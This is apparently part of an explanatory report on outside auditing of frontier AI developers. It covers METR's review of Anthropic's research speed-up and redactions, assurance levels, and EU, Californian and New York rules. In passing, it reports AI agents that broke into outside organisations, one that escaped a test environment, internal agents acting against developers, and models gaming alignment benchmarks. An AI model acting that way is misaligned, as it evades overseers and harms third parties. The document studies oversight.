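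Based on this and on evidence they could not publish, most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, where a grader can clearly tell success from failure. METR also guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration, but called this guess substantially uncertain.

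This estimate is compatible with the August claim, because the two figures measure different things. METR compared Anthropic's current pace of progress with its earlier pace, while Anthropic compared it with the pace it would have without AI. Suppose the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2. If AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without it would be 1.2, and AI would be speeding progress up by a factor of 2/1.2, or about 1.7, which fits "not yet by a factor of 2". The true factor could be higher, since AI was already helping somewhat before October 2025. The best evidence that the August report understated the speed-up is therefore Anthropic's private wording, which outsiders know about only because METR had access to it.

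METR's estimate bears more directly on the threshold in Anthropic's policy than on the August claim, because only the threshold compares the company's progress with its own past. Cotra reports that in the week METR published its assessment, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted parts, but concluded from the published version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

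### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's documents, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. METR says it could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A table in the assessment lists what METR could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny summarises the withheld items as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (getting more from the same compute), and details of forecasts and of the bottlenecks that might slow research.

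METR had less trouble with earlier work. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risk of AI agents inside the companies acting against their developers. Except where the report notes otherwise, none of the four companies redacted anything important to METR's conclusions.

Anthropic described the November redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Withholding this information is reasonable if fast progress is itself dangerous, since a detailed account of how Anthropic sped up could help other developers do the same. But a company protecting a commercial advantage would give the same reason, and readers cannot tell from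 the published text which redactions served which purpose.

METR reported the explanation without endorsing it, and noted that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Outsiders can examine the AECI analysis but not the evidence that persuaded most of the team. A second evaluator with the same access could write its own conclusion before reading METR's. If the two agreed, that would be much better evidence than METR's conclusion alone, and Anthropic would not have to publish anything more.

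Anthropic also withdrew some access. METR had planned to check how the company divided its compute between safety work and making models more capable, but Anthropic cancelled the check partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. The result might have been good or bad for Anthropic, but a developer that can cancel checks partway through could in principle cancel the ones that are going badly.

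### From a review to an audit

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, proposes making such inspections routine. The paper defines an audit as a rigorous third-party check of whether a developer's safety and security claims are true and its systems and practices meet the relevant standards. The auditor must have deep, secure access to non-public information. CAISI's test of GLM-5.2 would not count as an audit, because CAISI worked from weights that anyone could download.

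The paper has 48 authors, some of them from METR, AVERI and other groups that evaluate AI systems and might get more work if companies and governments took its advice. Its argument should still be judged on its merits. It says that developers cannot earn trust just by publishing more, because some safety details are legitimately secret and others mean little without expert interpretation. Readers of a published test result often cannot tell exactly how the developer ran the test, whether the result applies more widely, or whether somebody softened a bad finding. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) makes a similar case, saying that some information about the company's safety work could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive.

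Auditors would examine the whole company as well as its models. A developer's models might score well on every refusal test even if the developer stores their weights carelessly or secretly uses a dangerous model internally. The paper therefore covers theft of models and data, misuse, unintended AI behaviour, and wider social harms such as chatbot addiction.

Audits differ in how much they can establish, so the paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs.

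| Level | Evidence | What the auditor takes on trust | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly information from the company, and the properties of a particular system | Much of what the company says | The best current practice, recommended as a baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and a broader look at risks across the company | Fewer of the company's statements | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
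| AAL-3 | A fuller examination of systems, processes and risks | Few assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out significant deception by the company | Very little | Not yet feasible |

METR's assessment has some features of AAL-2, because METR saw much private information and studied the company instead of one product. But the assessment covered a single question, and METR depended on scores that Anthropic had measured and recorded. To reach AAL-4, METR would have needed a way to verify that nobody had altered those records and that they included every important model. Secure hardware might one day help by signing each test result as it is produced, though the attacks on current chips show why *Frontier AI Auditing* treats the top two levels as a research problem.

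A label such as AAL-1 would be useful to a deployer even if the audit were modest. The pharmacy company from the first section could tell from the label whether an auditor had checked the 2% figure independently or had mostly accepted the developer's account of the test.

### When a finding should expire

An audit result can go out of date within days because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore recommends that each finding come with the conditions under which it holds and expire automatically when any of those conditions is no longer true.

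Suppose an auditor confirms a harmful-response rate of 2% for a hosted chatbot. The finding might list the hash of the weights, the system prompt, the version of the safety filter and the temperature. If the host replaced the filter, the finding would lapse immediately, and the host would have to stop advertising the 2% rate until somebody tested the new set-up.

Some findings would stay valid longer than others, so the paper suggests automated monitoring for things that change quickly, such as the behaviour of an online interface, and regular audits for things that change slowly, such as how a company makes safety decisions. It also suggests a new review after a major release or serious incident.

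If the rule were applied strictly, findings would rarely be valid, because developers make many small changes and even correcting a typo in the system prompt would make a finding lapse. Auditors would have to decide in advance which changes matter, perhaps by running a short set of tests after each one and ordering a full review only if the results changed. The developer alone should not decide what counts as minor, which is also true of the plan by Charnock and colleagues to match access to the size of an update.

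METR's estimate is dated October 2026 in its title. METR reports that staff described early signs that AI might soon contribute to some parts of training with less human help. If that happens, a finding about the pace of progress in October would be weak evidence about the pace the following spring.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

A company that picks its own auditor can pick a lenient one, and an auditor that wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism. METR avoids part of this problem by taking no payment from Anthropic. It did accept free tokens (use of Anthropic's models), mostly to analyse data. METR says on its website that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have also given it access and tokens.

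Access probably puts more pressure on an evaluator than tokens do, because an evaluator that loses access to the leading developers can no longer do this kind of work. Bot Mutiny reports that METR acknowledges its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

Anthropic says its evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. It has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. But Anthropic itself selected the three evaluators it names, which are METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

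*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends compulsory disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms that would stop companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor, and new ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. It also calls for a nonprofit that would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, modeled on the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of American public companies. These are sensible remedies for lenient audits, but none would by itself oblige a developer to let an auditor in. That requires legal powers, which the next section covers.

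### Shared staff and a shared outlook

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised evaluators such as METR ongoing access like that of employees, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that, under the arrangement that followed, six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment.

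The comparison with banks annoyed Gyges (2026), who answers the title question of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* with "No". Gyges argues that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants, and that METR is socially close to the people it examines. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts people from AI labs. Gyges notes that accountants would generally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing.

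One member of the METR team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a stricter rule that would require a waiting period before anyone moved between auditing and industry, in either direction. This would make job offers less tempting, but it would also shrink the already small pool of people who understand how companies train frontier models, and the paper also calls for many more auditors.

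METR's record is a partial answer to Gyges. A group that only wanted to please Anthropic would not have published its verdicts on the February and August reports, or drawn attention to the redactions. But these criticisms concern what Anthropic wrote. METR cannot stop a release or order a repair, and Gyges is right that this makes it very different from a bank supervisor.

METR and Anthropic may also be inclined to read ambiguous evidence as a sign of acceleration, because many people at both organisations expect AI to advance very quickly. Gyges does not stress possible bias in this direction. Mowshowitz offers some reassurance, reporting that the METR team had not expected a substantial speed-up. An evaluator more sceptical about AI progress would still be a good choice for a second opinion.

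### Whether access yields evidence

Even generous access is of limited use to an evaluator who has no good way to draw conclusions from it. Irene Solaiman, who heads policy at Hugging Face, said in commenting on the six METR employees that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Outsiders can repeat very little of METR's November assessment.

Cotra (2026) makes the strongest form of the objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, arguing that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that companies do not make structured claims about the risk of losing control of AI that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute, and that researchers have no settled methods for measuring that risk. A good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that training taught the model to do well on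 the benchmark.

Confidential audits are harder to trust in AI than in finance. A financial auditor can keep a company's accounts private and still issue a trustworthy opinion, because accountants have detailed rules about what counts as revenue and readers know roughly what the auditor did. AI evaluators have no such rules, so when METR reports that progress has doubled, readers need to see its reasoning as well as its conclusion, and Anthropic redacted the reasoning. Other researchers also need to see this kind of evidence to develop better methods.

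Auditors can meanwhile check simpler things, such as which checkpoint a developer tested, whether a filter was running, when the staff began using a model, and whether a public report matches the private one. METR's most solid finding about the August report came from a check of this kind. METR compared two versions of the report and found that one expressed less certainty than the other, which it could do without settling how to measure acceleration.

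METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks for measuring ability are increasingly saturated, so future versions of the same analysis may be less informative about the pace of progress unless somebody builds harder tests.

Evaluators also depend on employees speaking frankly. METR's work at Anthropic relied on about fifteen interviews, and employees who are unsure what they may tell an outsider will probably say less. A written agreement on what they may discuss, and with whom, would protect both the employees and the company's secrets.

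### What companies did with outside findings

An audit makes a model safer only if somebody acts on it. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, looks for public evidence that companies have acted on outside evaluations. Stephen Casper, one of its four authors, also contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*.

The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. The researchers classified 211 as adverse, meaning that each concerned an identifiable model or developer and might point to a credible hazard under the developers' own published safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk.

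For each of the 179 findings, they looked for a specific and proportionate response that the company had documented publicly and explicitly linked to the finding. A change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access would count. They found such a response to 25 of the findings and none to the other 154 (86%).

Companies may have acted on some of the 86% of problems that the study counted as having no response. A developer might repair a fault without announcing it, or announce the repair without crediting the evaluator, and the study would count both as no response. Some evaluators also report faults privately before a release, as SecureBio did when it found that GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals depended on filters. If the company fixes such a fault and never writes about it, the public record doesn't show the fix.

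The company's silence is still a problem for anyone relying on the model. A deployer that reads about a jailbreak in an institute's report needs to know whether the current version is still vulnerable, and for most of these findings it could not learn this from the company's public documents. A developer could fix this with little effort by publishing a list of outside findings, with the checkpoint each one applied to, what the company changed and who retested it.

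Governments did not do much better. The Belfer Center researchers found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action. They compare this with practice in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and conclude that companies would respond more consistently if there were formal procedures for responding to findings and following them up.

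## The EU Code of Practice and what regulators can demand

Anthropic showed METR its records voluntarily, but under the European Union's AI Act, a regulator can require a developer to provide such records. The Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are harms large enough to affect public health, security or society as a whole. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces these rules.

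The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives companies the practical details. Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists the signatories, which include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as xAI, which signed only the safety chapter. Meta, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek are not on the list. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

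Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large cyberattacks; loss of human control over a model; and mass manipulation. It must also look for other risks. A model's file at the AI Office may therefore cover nerve agents in detail but omit the overdose questions that worry the pharmacy company.

### What the developer must report

Before releasing a model, a signatory writes a Model Report that describes each version of the model and provides the system prompt. The report also explains why the risks are acceptable and lists foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. These conditions resemble the expiry dates that *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes for audit findings, except that the developer chooses the conditions.

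The report must also explain how the developer ran and scored each relevant evaluation, and compare the risks with safeguards in place against what the model can do when testers try to draw out its full capabilities. For each evaluation, the developer includes at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs. If an LLM judge had mislabelled one answer in ten, a sample of five would have only a 41% chance of containing a mistake, compared with 96% for a sample of 30. The AI Office should use its power to ask for more samples.

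The developer must give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market, redacted only where national security law requires it. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, it can accept a shorter interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the rest. The Code doesn't require the developer to wait for approval, so people may already be using a model when the AI Office finds a flaw in the developer's tests.

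The public sees much less, because a signatory publishes a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it can leave out commercial secrets and details that would weaken its safeguards.

### Standards for tests and testers

Under the Code, an evaluation must give accurate results in the test setting, be a reasonable guide to behaviour outside it, and be reproducible. Suggested ways to show this include using large enough samples, keeping test data out of training, repeating tests under different conditions and reporting how often human labellers agreed. These suggestions cover most of the problems that Zhang, Larsen and Young found, but the Code sets no numerical thresholds, such as a minimum number of harmful requests or a maximum error rate for a judge.

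Testers must bring out at least as much of a model's ability as the relevant attackers could. To the extent that the developer relies on safeguards, testers must also test them against attacks such as jailbreaks and further training. A signatory that releases open weights and relies on refusals could hardly meet this standard without training an altered copy of the model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

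Signatories must also have qualified, financially independent outside evaluators test the model. The Code lets a developer skip this if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, or if the developer searched early and found nobody qualified. A public call open for 20 business days would count as a search. The developer must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable, and justify the exception in its report. This is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but the AI Office should check whether the terms on offer deter good evaluators.

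After release, the developer must give outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer. The developer cannot retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. METR had weaker protection when it reviewed the gpt-oss tests, because it needed OpenAI's approval to publish.

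### A patched checkpoint under the Code

Suppose a signatory releases version 1 of a model, and outsiders find 100 prompts that get it to help with a nerve agent. The signatory then trains a patch, which produces version 2.

Version 2 is a new checkpoint but legally the same model, so the developer updates its existing Model Report. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies writing their own safety policies, quotes the Commission's guidelines, which treat anything the developer later builds from the same original training run as part of the same model's lifecycle.

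The developer must update its report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for acceptable risk. The 100 prompts may have done that before anyone trained a patch. Another listed ground is further training that materially changes what the model can do or tends to do. If a deliberate change triggers the update, the developer must finish a full risk assessment and the new report before releasing the change, though it can reuse earlier work that is still valid.

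This rule works poorly for safety patches. A patch that greatly improves refusals is a material change, so on a strict reading users would keep the faulty version until the developer finished its assessment. The developer could argue that a safer version does not undermine its case, and the wording allows both readings. A patch that makes no material difference needs no update, but the developer decides what is material.

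The developer may hope to avoid outside testing by showing that version 2 is similarly safe to version 1, or safer. It must make this comparison separately for each systemic risk. Version 1 can serve as the reference only if it was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025, or if it has been through a full assessment and the AI Office has the report. The developer must also know version 1 well and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The nerve agent prompts might be such grounds, in which case the developer would need a different reference.

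If version 1 qualifies, version 2 must then meet three conditions:

- It creates no materially different way for the harm to happen.
- It scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible error and minor gains that do not materially raise the risk.
- It has no known difference that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk.

A safety patch mostly changes what the model refuses, so benchmarks of dangerous ability would be of little use to the developer here. A patch can also weaken refusals on other topics, as Arif and colleagues' later patches did. A developer that tested only requests about nerve agents could miss weaker refusals of requests about cyberattacks and honestly report no known difference. It should therefore also test refusals for harms that the patch was not meant to affect.

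| What the developer finds | Before it releases version 2 | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|
| The patch makes no material difference | No update to the report | The AI Office, if it asks |
| A material change, but version 2 is similarly safe or safer than a valid reference | Full assessment and updated report; no outside evaluators needed | The AI Office |
| A material change and no valid reference | Full assessment, updated report and outside evaluators, if it can find any | The AI Office and the evaluators, with a public summary where necessary |

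The AI Office gets an updated report within five business days of the developer's final approval. If version 1 later stops qualifying as a reference, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

Risk could rise gradually over a chain of such comparisons, as it can over a series of open-weight releases. The Code limits this by having every developer define fixed levels of risk in advance, including at least one its model has not reached, but the developer chooses where those levels lie.

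### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Office's powers over these developers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the developers' own duties began. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (高, 2026), lists powers to demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model and require access to it (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under Article 101, the AI Office can also fine companies for giving it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, including false safety claims.

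In extreme cases the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as its spokesman Thomas Regnier pointed out in September (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall would work well against a hosted model. With an open-weight model, it could stop the developer from distributing the files but would not reach copies people had already downloaded.

The Act also covers companies outside the EU that supply the European market. CAISI could test GLM-5.2's public weights but had no power to make Z.ai answer questions. The AI Office could ask Z.ai which checkpoint it had tested and how, if the model counts as one with systemic risk.

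The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents such developers. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) puts the number of recipients at more than 30.

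A harder case followed in October. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents broke into outside organisations during the summer. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies, because it exempts research and an OpenAI agent had escaped from a test environment. If the Act does not apply, the AI Office could have full powers over a released model but very little say over a more dangerous one still in testing.

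None of these reports mentions a compulsory evaluation, a recall or a fine. The AI Office may also struggle to check many models itself. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

### Disclosure laws in California and New York

American state laws rely more on disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework that includes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new or substantially modified model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and state how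 far outside evaluators were involved.

A developer can comply by stating that no outsider was involved. Under SB 53, the hypothetical patch would require a new report only if it substantially modified the model, and the developer would again be the first to judge whether it did.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer.

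New York's RAISE Act, as amended, is similar but does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither state requires an outside test before release.

### Proposals in Congress

US federal rules on outside evaluation are still only proposals. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that OpenAI supports, would require leading developers to embed outside evaluators in their work. This would resemble METR's arrangement at Anthropic, except that the company could not end it at will. Mills describes a Senate bill from Brian Schatz and Mark Warner that would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with fines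 of up to $250,000 per violation per day.

Congress would also have to decide whether evaluators need a licence. Without licences, new evaluators could start work quickly, an advantage when so few exist, but nobody could bar a lenient evaluator from practising. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends accreditation partly for this reason.

### Punishing false claims afterwards

Governments can also let companies make whatever safety claims they like and punish them for claims that turn out to be untrue. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can already act against unfair or deceptive business practices. It can subpoena a company's documents and require its staff to testify. State attorneys general can bring similar cases under their states' consumer protection laws.

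With a subpoena, investigators can obtain evidence that no outside tester could get by questioning a model, such as internal test results that contradict a public claim. They would still have to establish which version of the model people were using at the time. Signed records of the kind Tan and colleagues propose would help, because they tie a developer's claim to particular files.

This approach works only when a company has made a claim. Z.ai published no refusal rate for GLM-5.2, so nobody could accuse it of inflating one. Fear of lawsuits might also lead other developers to publish less, or to replace figures with phrases too vague to disprove. Lawsuits also tend to come after people have been hurt, so they are a poor safeguard against a model that could help someone make a weapon.

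### Whether outside checks should be compulsory

When outside testing is voluntary, companies can skip it. The Future of Life Institute found no mention of outside testing for Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 or Qwen3-Max. Companies that do invite evaluators can withhold data from them, and the Belfer Center found that they seldom document a response to significant findings. A law could require companies to give evaluators access and respond to what they find.

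Compulsory checks would also take time and money. At 20 business days per evaluation, a developer that updated its model every month would spend nearly the whole month waiting for results. The exception for similarly safe models reduces this burden, and the Code lets small companies send less detailed reports. A badly designed law could still favour large developers, which can more easily afford the staff to comply.

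A more serious objection is that the tests may not be good enough to enforce. In Zhang's experiment, the wording of the judge's prompt could decide whether a model met a fixed limit, and developers would quickly learn which wording to use. Cotra's doubts about whether anyone can yet audit the risk of losing control of AI apply even more strongly to a legal pass mark.

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American digital rights group, supports outside assessment but warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly built system could overlook the most important risks, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

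Miranda Bogen, who co-wrote the analysis, told Rubio-Licht that evaluators also need measurement standards, a way to tell the right people about a failed check, and rules that force companies to fix what they find. Bogen said that without a clear division of responsibility, evaluations could end up "as a checkbox exercise". A developer might then hire the cheapest acceptable evaluator, file the report and release the model unchanged.

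Weak testing methods are a good argument against setting pass marks in law, but not against compulsory access and record-keeping. Even without a perfect measure of harm, a regulator can require a developer to name the checkpoint it tested, keep that version available, disclose the judge model and its prompt, and publish a response to each serious finding. These duties would cost much less than a full outside evaluation of every update, and they would let a second tester check the first tester's work.
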